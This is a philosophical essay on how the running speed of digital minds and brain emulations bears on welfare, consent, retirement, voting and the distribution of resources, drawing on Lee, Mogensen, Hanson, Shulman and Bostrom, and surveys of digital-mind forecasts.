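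Lee (2013), in *Subjective Duration*, begins with a thought experiment that seems to favour subjective time. In it, you must have an hour of pain, either normally or with all your brain's processing running twice as fast. The fast hour will be just like two ordinary hours of the same pain. Lee thinks the common-sense choice is the normal hour, even though both last an hour by the clock.

He then argues that this preference is hard to justify. In his view, the stream of consciousness is a series of short experiences, each of which presents a small stretch of events all at once. A feeling of duration belongs to one of these experiences, such as thinking back over how long a pain has lasted, and the series as a whole has no felt length.

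Suppose two people, one with a faster brain, both feel steady pain of the same intensity for five minutes. At every moment, each feels the same pain. The person with the faster brain may later feel that it lasted longer, but Lee attributes this to the later impression and finds no difference in the pains themselves.

This has uncomfortable consequences, which Lee accepts. Five minutes and fifteen minutes of steady pain in the same person would also feel no different in themselves. Yet judging a pain by the later impression of how long it lasted seems wrong, because a drug that made people remember a long operation as short would not make the pain during it less bad. The impression may also change from one minute to the next, or never form. Lee concludes that this is a problem for anyone who wants to add up pleasure and pain, which includes almost everyone who thinks they matter.

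His argument is as much a problem for measuring a life in clock time as for measuring it in subjective time. If an experience has no length of its own, we can still measure it with a clock or by counting brain activity, but we can't tell from how it feels which measure to use. We might be able to tell from the pause case, because it concerns whether anything is felt at all.

Research on animals is of limited help. A human sees a flickering light as steady once it flickers about 60 times a second. The threshold is 146 for the pied flycatcher, a small bird, between 200 and 350 for honeybees, dragonflies and flies, and 15 for the leatherback turtle. Some researchers take this as a sign that birds and insects experience more subjective time per second. Jason Schukraft, whose work prompted Mogensen's paper, put the chance of morally important differences of this kind between species at 70%. Mogensen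 puts it between 10% and 30%, mainly because he doubts that the differences would matter morally.

Flicker tests measure how finely an animal's sight divides up time, but not necessarily how fast its whole mind runs. Lee notes that human hearing is much better than sight at separating events in time, but time doesn't seem to pass more slowly when we listen. In a free-fall experiment he describes, people thought their own fall had lasted unusually long, but they were no better at reading a display that flickered slightly too fast for them.

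An emulation's operator knows its speed, so there is no need to estimate it with flicker tests. A human emulation at *s* = 1,000 could see a light flicker up to 60,000 times per clock second, which is still 60 times per subjective second. It is uncertain how much the emulation's extra subjective time matters, and we can't find out by measuring an animal's flicker threshold.

### The same computing, used in two ways

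If the computing a mind needs is proportional to its speed, the computing that runs one mind at *s* = 1,000 could instead run 1,000 minds at human speed. Suppose every mind enjoys each subjective hour equally, and each arrangement runs for one clock year.

| | 1,000 minds at human speed | One mind at *s* = 1,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Subjective years in total | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Clock years of experience in total | 1,000 | 1 |
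| Welfare if subjective time counts | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Welfare if clock time counts | 1,000 | 1 |

If subjective time counts, the two arrangements contain equal welfare. If clock time counts, the 1,000 slower minds have a thousand times as much. The same ratios apply to suffering if the lives are ones of constant pain, so the arrangement with slower minds is a thousand times worse if clock time counts.

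The choice of measure could therefore change any estimate of how much welfare digital minds will have, such as the expert forecasts in *Futures with Digital Minds* (Caviola and Saad, 2025).

The same amount of subjective time can differ in value depending on how it is divided among minds. One mind that lives for 1,000 years may get bored, or may finish projects that nobody could complete in a year. Bostrom also argues that, if what matters is satisfying desires, giving an existing person extra years is better than creating someone new to live them. The existing person has been hoping for a good future, so the extra years satisfy earlier wishes as well as present ones.

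The clock-time result also depends on how the minds share hardware. If each of the 1,000 minds has its own processors and runs continuously, together they have 1,000 clock years of experience in a year. One fast machine could instead run them in turn at *s* = 1,000, each for a thousandth of the time, so that each still averages human speed. If pauses don't count, each mind would then have only a thousandth of a clock year of experience, and the total would fall to one clock year. The minds wouldn't notice the change, but by this measure it would remove 99.9% of their welfare.

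### Speeding up good lives and bad ones

Whether it is better to speed up a life or slow it down depends partly on what stays the same when the speed changes.

| What stays the same | If subjective time counts | If clock time counts |
|---|---|---|
| Clock time, such as an hour's wait for help | Speed up good experiences and slow down bad ones | Speed makes no difference |
| Subjective time, such as a life of 80 subjective years | Speed makes no difference | Slow down good experiences and speed up bad ones |

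Suppose an em is in pain and a repair will take one clock hour. The em suffers for 1,000 subjective hours at *s* = 1,000, one hour at human speed, and 3.6 seconds at *s* = 1/1,000. If subjective time counts, its operator should slow it down as far as possible, and pausing it would be best. If clock time counts, slowing it down achieves nothing. On this view, the hour of pain is as bad at a millionth of human speed as at full speed, but if pauses don't count, the harm disappears when the speed reaches zero. It is hard to see why the last tiny reduction in speed should remove all of the harm.

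Suppose the em has to go through a fixed series of painful memories that takes one subjective hour. If subjective time counts, its speed makes no difference to how much it suffers. If clock time counts, the operator should run it as fast as the hardware allows, since at *s* = 1,000 the pain lasts 3.6 seconds of clock time.

Measuring by the clock gives its least attractive result in cases of torture. At *s* = 1,000,000, an owner could put an em through a subjective century of torture in about 53 minutes. By the clock, that is no worse than 53 minutes of the same torture at human speed, although the victim would remember a hundred years of it. Mogensen could say that the memories, and the despair that built up along the way, are further harms, but most people would think the century of pain was itself the main harm.

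Measuring lives in clock time creates a similar problem for happy lives. Under the cost formula used earlier, an hour of clock time costs 1.01 at human speed and 0.0101 at a ten-thousandth of human speed. If clock time counts, the money for one happy hour at human speed would buy 100 equally valuable hours at the slower speed, though each would contain only about a third of a second of thought. A society that wanted as much happiness as possible would then fill its computers with people running extremely slowly.

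The subjective measure also has consequences that some people will dislike. At *s* = 1,000,000, one second of mild pleasure in an em counts as much as eleven and a half days of it in a human. But the em has eleven and a half days of thoughts and sensations in that second, so this is easier to accept than the value that clock time gives to a nearly motionless life.

Someone unsure which measure is right could average the two, weighting each by its probability. Suppose there is a 10% chance that subjective time counts and a 90% chance that clock time does, and let an hour of pain at human speed have a badness of 1 on either measure. A clock hour of the same pain at *s* = 1,000 then has an expected badness of 0.1 × 1,000 + 0.9 × 1, or about 101. So even someone who strongly doubts that subjective time counts would still give fast minds a great deal of weight.

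That result depends on treating human speed as the common standard. Suppose instead that an hour of pain at *s* = 1,000 has a badness of 1 on both measures. With the same probabilities as before, an hour at human speed has an expected badness of 0.1 × 0.001 + 0.9 × 1, or about 0.9, so the fast hour is only about 1.1 times as bad as the slow one. Human speed seems the natural standard to us because human pain is the kind we know, but a kilo-em could give the same reason for using its own speed.

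## Who decides the speed, and what it does to a population

Someone has to set each mind's speed, regardless of whether subjective time or clock time matters more, and the parties who might set it want different things.

Owners want output, and a subjective hour costs about the same over a wide range of speeds. An owner would therefore run a mind at whatever speed suited the job, perhaps the 1,000 times human speed that Hanson considers typical, and pause it when the work ran out. Shulman and Bostrom (2020), in *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, expect some owners to erase outdated minds rather than pause them, because they could then immediately load the newest edition onto the same hardware.

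A free worker might have little more choice over its speed. Hanson expects competition to push almost all wages to within a factor of four of the cost of hardware and utilities. Suppose an em pays $2 for each subjective hour and works 12 hours of a 24-hour subjective day. It needs $4 per working hour to break even, whether it runs at human speed or a thousand times faster. If it earned $8 an hour, the top of Hanson's range, it could save half its pay. Slowing down wouldn't make its subjective day cheaper, so it could cut costs only by resting less. It would probably run at the same speed as its colleagues.

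A government that wanted order would worry about anyone who could run much faster than its police. If the police run at *s* = 1,000 and a group of plotters runs at *s* = 1,000,000, then in one clock hour the police have six weeks to investigate and the plotters have 114 years to prepare. The obvious response is a speed limit close to the speed of the police. Enforcing it would probably take close surveillance, which Hanson thinks would be hard to manage even for a limit on copying.

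Fast government has its own dangers. Hanson thinks strong central rulers would be more feasible among ems, partly because leaders could run faster than their subjects. Sandberg points out that many human institutions have layers that change at different rates, such as constitutions that change more slowly than laws and policies. He says control fails when these layers become disconnected. If a parliament at human speed spent a month investigating police who ran at *s* = 1,000, the police would have 83 subjective years to prepare their answers.

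### Slow retirement

Hanson told The Jim Rutt Show that the typical em would have to retire after roughly a subjective century, because by then its mind would be too inflexible to compete with younger ems. According to *Artificial Robot Brains Take Over the World*, Reason's review of Hanson's book, the em could then be erased or archived, or its investments could pay for it to run very slowly.

Running a retired em slowly is very cheap, but the em may not experience much of its retirement. The table uses the earlier low estimate of $2 per subjective hour. Hanson expects the age of ems to last only a year or two by the clock before something else replaces it. If it lasts two years, an em running at a millionth of human speed will experience about one minute in that time.

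| Speed factor | Processing cost over two clock years | Subjective time lived |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | $35 million | 2,000 years |
| 1 | $35,000 | 2 years |
| 1/1,000 | $35 | 17.5 hours |
| 1/1,000,000 | 4 cents | 63 seconds |

Storing the mind on hard disks at 5 cents an hour would add about $880 at any speed. Slowing down from a thousandth of human speed to a millionth would cut the total bill by only 4%, while removing 99.9% of the retiree's remaining life. Slowing down that much would make financial sense only if storage were much cheaper relative to processing, as Hanson assumes.

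Hanson writes in his book that ems could be sure of "a comfortable indefinite retirement". In his 2016 Econlib review, Bryan Caplan quotes this as one of the claims he thinks greatly overstate ems' quality of life. On Hanson's own figures, the retirement is indefinite only in clock time, not in the time the ems experience.

Slowing down does not by itself buy more life either. If cost is proportional to speed, an em with enough savings for one subjective year gets that year whether it runs for nine clock hours at *s* = 1,000 or for a thousand clock years at *s* = 1/1,000. The slow retiree also risks losing most of that year if its society collapses.

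Running slowly gives the em more subjective time because its savings earn interest. If investments double every month along with Hanson's economy, and the price of running stays the same, the em could live on the interest at about eight times human speed. Over two clock years it would get nearly 17 subjective years and still have its original savings. It could get even more by pausing first, since each month it waited would double the subjective time it could buy. An em that cared only about its expected amount of subjective time should wait another month whenever the chance of losing everything in that month was below one half, so if the risk always stayed below that level, it would stay paused forever.

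A retiree might also slow down in order to see the future. At the middle estimate of the slowest sensible speed, a ten-billionth of human speed, a thousand-year era would last about three subjective seconds. As Grace notes, the retiree would then go almost directly into whatever came next. It would be relying on whoever ran the next society to want to keep the retiree.

### Slowing a mind without asking

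Suppose an owner cuts an em's speed from 1,000 to 1 for a clock day without telling it. The change causes no pain, and if the em's virtual room slows down too, the em notices nothing. Whether it loses any life depends on what will end its life. If it has money for 50 more subjective years, it still gets them, slightly later. If its hardware will shut down on a fixed date, it loses 999 subjective days, or about 2.7 years, which is the same kind of loss as dying early.

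A slowed em can also lose its place in the world, which is more like exile than injury. At *s* = 1/1,000, Hanson's economy would double every 44 subjective minutes. Within a subjective afternoon, the em's skills would be out of date, and any friends still running at *s* = 1,000 would have lived through several centuries. Sandberg argues that people can remain themselves through a large change if it happens gradually, but may lose their identity if it happens all at once. An em that returned to its old speed would have to catch up with all those changes at once.

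Even if the em lost nothing, the owner might still have wronged it. A doctor who anaesthetised a healthy patient overnight without asking would wrong the patient, even if the patient would have slept the whole time anyway.

Speeding a mind up without consent can be worse. If someone raises an em to *s* = 1,000 and leaves it alone for a weekend, it spends five and a half subjective years in solitary confinement. The strongest case for changing an em's speed without consent is an emergency, such as when it is in severe pain, can't answer questions, and is waiting for a repair. Slowing or pausing it then would be like sedating an injured person.

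*Rules*, a chapter of Hanson's book, notes that em courts could find out what archived or retired ems want by asking them. But if a retiree running at a millionth of human speed needs ten subjective seconds to answer, the court waits nearly four months. The court could speed the em up to ask, but that would change its speed without its consent. It would be easier to ask every em before it retired which speeds it would accept and what should wake it.

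### Status, wealth and conversation

In *The Ghosts Of Em*, Hanson compares slow retirees to ghosts. They respond slowly, cling to old habits and have little wealth or influence. They may watch working ems, who usually need a special view to see them and can safely ignore them. Because speed costs money, an em with more to spend would seem more alive. An em whose career and investments failed could slow down many times before erasure was the only step left.

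Fast ems would have other status advantages. They would be first to hear news and take up new fashions, and would find it easier to organise during a dispute with slower ems. Slow ems would seem closer to death, because their society might end after they had experienced little subjective time. But Hanson thinks slow ems would be respected for taking the long view, and others might trust a few of them to manage long-term investments.

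Pay could look very equal or very unequal, depending on whether it was measured per subjective hour or per clock hour. An em at human speed and an em at *s* = 1,000 might both earn $4 per subjective hour of work and live equally well, but the faster em would earn a thousand times as much per clock hour. A tax on clock income would treat the faster em as rich, although it would spend nearly all its income on staying alive at that speed.

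Hanson doubts that ems would do much to reduce inequality. In *Em Redistribution*, he argues that governments today mostly try to reduce one small kind of inequality, the gap in average income between families in the same country. In the United States, he says, this gap is only a third as large as the one between siblings. Ems would have less inequality of this kind, because most would earn close to subsistence. The largest gaps would be between clans, each containing all the copies of one original person. Some clans would have far more members and resources than others, but governments have rarely taken from large families to give to small ones.

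He expects that if humans and ems shared a tax system, money would flow from humans to ems, since a typical em would have less money than the poorest human. A government that wanted to save on aid might even require human recipients to become ems.

Wealth could also become more concentrated. In *The Future of Inequality*, Hanson argues that when some people live much longer than others, the largest fortunes become less rare. By his estimate, a fortune ten times as large is about 25 times as rare among the rich today, and he expects it to be only ten times as rare in the future. Slow retirees could add to this effect if they left their money invested through many doublings of the economy.

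Sandberg worries more about the people who can't afford to keep up. Where the fastest competitor takes most of the reward, slower ones earn less, so they have less to spend on speed and fall further behind. Newcomers may be unable to enter. He also notes that the slowest participant sets the pace of a conversation, which gives fast minds a reason to talk mostly to one another. Organisations already tend to leave out members who are slow to reply.

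A ten-minute talk with a human would last almost a subjective week for an em at *s* = 1,000. One of Hanson's readers thought it would feel like tennis to the slower side and like chess by mail to the faster, with a reply every week or two. That exaggerates the delay at this speed, since a human who takes ten seconds to reply keeps the em waiting less than three subjective hours. The same reply would take a subjective week at about *s* = 60,000. Another reader expected ems to rely on written messages, which each side could answer at its own pace. That would keep the two sides in touch, but it wouldn't help a human who had to settle an argument the same day.

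### One mind, one vote

Hanson thinks that one vote per em would work badly, and that weighting votes by speed seems feasible. Suppose a city has 1,000 ems at human speed and ten at *s* = 1,000. The city must choose between better storage for retirees, which all the slower ems want, and faster network links, which all the faster ones want.

| Rule | Votes for storage | Votes for links |
|---|---|---|
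| One vote per mind | 1,000 | 10 |
| Votes weighted by speed | 1,000 | 10,000 |

Now suppose one of the fast ems replaces itself with 1,000 copies at human speed, which cost about the same to run. If each mind has one vote, its side now has 1,009 votes and wins. Under speed-weighted voting, its side still has 10,000 votes, so copying gains nothing.

Weighting votes by speed has its own drawback, because ems pay for speed. In a discussion of democracy among ems on the forum LessWrong, one member asked whether an em at *s* = 10 should have ten votes, since a leader's four-year term would last 40 subjective years for that em. Another replied that this would roughly mean more power for the rich. The first answered that the rich already have plenty of ways to buy influence, and that speed might not be the cheapest.

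Ems might also speed up just for election day. To prevent this, officials could weight each vote by the em's average speed over the whole term, but they would have to track every em's hardware for years. Hanson accepts that the system would need intrusive monitoring.

Another solution is for copies to share their original's vote, as one of the LessWrong commenters proposed and Shulman and Bostrom also suggest. In the example, the 1,000 copies would have a thousandth of a vote each, so storage would still win by 1,000 votes to ten. This rule stops ems from gaining votes by copying themselves and doesn't give them more votes for running faster. However, it favours whoever had votes when it began, and a member of a large clan might never have a meaningful say.

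Retirees would do worst if votes were weighted by speed. A billion of them at a millionth of human speed would have as many votes as one working em at a thousand times human speed, yet they would depend on others to respect their property. Hanson answers that workers today could rob retirees of their investments but don't. A defender of his added that people who haven't retired are too mixed a group to unite for this, just as right-handed people don't unite to rob the left-handed. But today's retirees can vote and can respond to a threat within the hour, while very slow ems would have little voting power and could do little in that time.

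Weighting by speed makes most sense for decisions about daily life, because fast ems experience more of it in each clock year. It makes less sense for deciding whether to erase the retirees, who have as much to lose as anyone.

### Should speed be for sale?

Some of Hanson's readers opposed letting ems buy speed. One expected ems to treat processing power as a fundamental right and ration it fairly, noting that people today can't sell their kidneys. Another replied that food and drinking water are for sale, and that banning a voluntary trade only takes away people's options. A third preferred to tax the fastest ems and use the money to speed up the rest. When a reader worried about ems' quality of life, Hanson called the concern reasonable but said he saw nothing in his analysis of speeds that made their lives look worse.

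A harsher critic thought that an em at *s* = 1,000 would cheat slower ones out of everything they owned. A defender answered that trade can benefit both sides even when one is far richer, and another reader remarked that thinking faster doesn't stop a fool from being a fool. A slow em could also speed up for an important deal. Ten clock minutes at *s* = 1,000 would cost about $333, or 83 hours' pay for a worker on $4 an hour, which is affordable when buying a home but not for everyday bargaining.

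Copying would undermine equal rations of computing, as it would equal votes. Suppose a city has enough computing for a total speed of 1,000 and divides it equally among ten ems, so that each runs at *s* = 100. If one of them makes 90 copies of itself, everyone slows to *s* = 10, and the copier and its copies have 91% of the computing. A right to speed would therefore need a limit on copying, or a rule that copies share one ration.

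### What fast minds could claim

Shulman and Bostrom see a similar problem with a universal basic income. If digital minds can multiply quickly and have an equal claim to it, payments would shrink until humans couldn't live on them. Humans might do even worse if the aim were to benefit everyone equally, since the money that keeps a human alive for a day might keep a digital mind running for a year.

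Shulman and Bostrom's paper defines a "super-beneficiary" as a being that is superhumanly efficient at turning resources into well-being. It lists nine ways for digital minds to become super-beneficiaries, including low living costs, more intense pleasure and faster thinking. Over the cheap range of speeds, a fast mind gets no more subjective time per dollar than a slow one, but it can use far more dollars. A human with a million dollars can buy comfort and perhaps a few more years. At $2 per subjective hour, a digital mind could spend the same million on 57 extra years and, at *s* = 1,000, live through them in three weeks. Shulman and Bostrom expect these gains to stay nearly proportional to spending until the mind approaches the limits of its hardware.

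Extra speed also benefits someone who already exists. Some philosophers think we should improve the lives of existing people but have no duty to create more happy people. They can ignore the interests of a billion copies that nobody has made yet, but not so easily those of an existing em that would live 57 more years if it had the money.

A post on the Effective Altruism Forum, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that the paper confuses individuals with groups. The paper defines super-beneficiaries as individuals, but the first item on its list is rapid reproduction. A huge population could have a strong claim even if each member benefited no more than a human would. The criticism is fair, but it doesn't affect the argument from speed, because the extra years all go to one mind.

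Mogensen's doubts about subjective time weaken that argument more, because if clock time is what counts, the million dollars buys the fast mind only three weeks.

Others accept that fast minds would benefit more but deny that anyone must give them everything. Under many moral theories, people may keep what they own even when a stranger would gain more from it. Shulman and Bostrom reply that ordinary commitments to fair welfare payments, equal votes and the freedom to reproduce would be enough to cause serious conflict. They also discuss Nicholas Agar's argument that humans have a reason not to create such beings, because humans would owe them so much.

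As a compromise, they suggest giving 99.99% of resources to super-beneficiaries and 0.01% to humans. Someone who wants to maximize total well-being would lose almost nothing, and humans could still be very rich because the economy would be enormous. If it doubled every month, as Hanson forecasts, then after two years 0.01% of it would be about 1,700 times the size of today's entire economy.

Keeping the agreement would be harder than making it. At *s* = 1,000, digital minds that promised to support humans for ten clock years would have to keep that promise through 10,000 subjective years of politics among themselves. Shulman and Bostrom propose creating a large majority of digital minds that want to uphold the arrangement, though they ask whether it would be wrong to design someone to consent.

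### How many minds, and how much life

In practice, the weight of such claims would depend on how many digital minds there are and how much welfare they have. Estimates of both can change greatly with the speed one assumes.

For *Futures with Digital Minds*, Lucius Caviola and Bradford Saad surveyed 67 people in February and March 2025, including AI researchers, philosophers, forecasters and specialists in digital minds. They defined a digital mind as a computer system capable of subjective experience, and asked participants to count only those whose capacity for welfare was at least roughly that of a typical human. The median estimate of the chance that such minds would exist was 20% by 2030 and 50% by 2050. Participants were also asked to assume that the first digital mind was a machine-learning system created by 2040. Their median forecast was that digital minds would together match the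 welfare capacity of a billion humans within five years. Caviola and Saad warn that their sample probably overrepresents people who think digital minds are likely or important.

The survey's "Speed" heading covers how quickly this total capacity would grow. The question about matching a billion humans is about capacity at a given time, with no reference to how fast the minds run. Two participants could therefore both expect a million digital minds with human feelings at *s* = 1,000 and give answers a thousandfold apart. One who measures welfare in subjective time could say that these minds match a billion humans, while one who measures it in clock time would say a million.

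The same ambiguity affects another result. Most participants doubted that minds with more than 1,000 times a human's welfare capacity would contribute much to the total within ten years. If subjective time counts, an ordinary human emulation running at *s* = 1,001 would pass that threshold.

Shiller (2026), in *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds*, counts a system as a digital mind if it has enough of certain observable traits, whether or not it is conscious: lasting goals, a stable personality, the ability to act in an open-ended environment, the ability to learn, and general intelligence. It doesn't need all of them. Shiller estimates that there could be hundreds of millions of digital minds by the early 2030s and billions by 2050, though the uncertainty spans several orders of magnitude. In the median case, the largest group is AIs made for consumers, such as virtual friends, personal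 secretaries and game characters.

He reaches these figures in two ways. First, he counts the roles digital minds might fill and estimates how many people will want each. If a single model on one group of chips acts as a friend to a hundred users, it counts as a hundred minds. Second, he starts from the total computing power of AI chips, assumes digital minds use some share of it, and converts that share into a number of individuals.

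Changing the assumed speed affects the two methods differently. The table assumes that both methods give a billion minds at human speed, that every mind runs all the time, and that computing needs are proportional to speed.

| Speed factor | Minds, counting roles | Subjective years per clock year | Minds, counting computing | Subjective years per clock year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 1 billion | 100 million | 10 billion | 1 billion |
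| 1 | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion | 1 billion |
| 1,000 | 1 billion | 1 trillion | 1 million | 1 billion |

If a population estimate is based on the number of roles to be filled, running the minds faster increases the total amount of life they live without changing how many there are. If the estimate is based on the available computing, faster minds each use more of it, so there are fewer of them and the total amount of life stays the same. Multiplying a population from one method by a speed that doesn't fit it could give a result that is wrong by a factor of a thousand.

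But few minds would run all the time. A billion virtual friends that think at human speed, but only during the half hour a day when their users talk to them, would live about 21 million subjective years per clock year. Shiller treats activity levels and the amount of computation as measures separate from the number of individuals. He also scores how strongly a system shows the five traits, but speed isn't one of them, so a mind at *s* = 1,000 counts the same as a slower one with the same abilities.

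A commenter on *The Future of Inequality* argued that ems would be more like functions in a computer program, which start when called and vanish when they finish. If so, it would make no sense to ask how many ems existed, but one could still add up their subjective hours.

That total would not show how the hours were divided into lives. Hanson expects short-lived copies, many of which would do a single task lasting about a subjective hour. A machine that ran such copies one after another at *s* = 1,000 would hold only one mind at a time but run nearly 8.8 million in a clock year. Shulman and Bostrom argue that if dying young is a serious loss to someone who could have lived much longer, minds like these would have an especially strong claim to more time.
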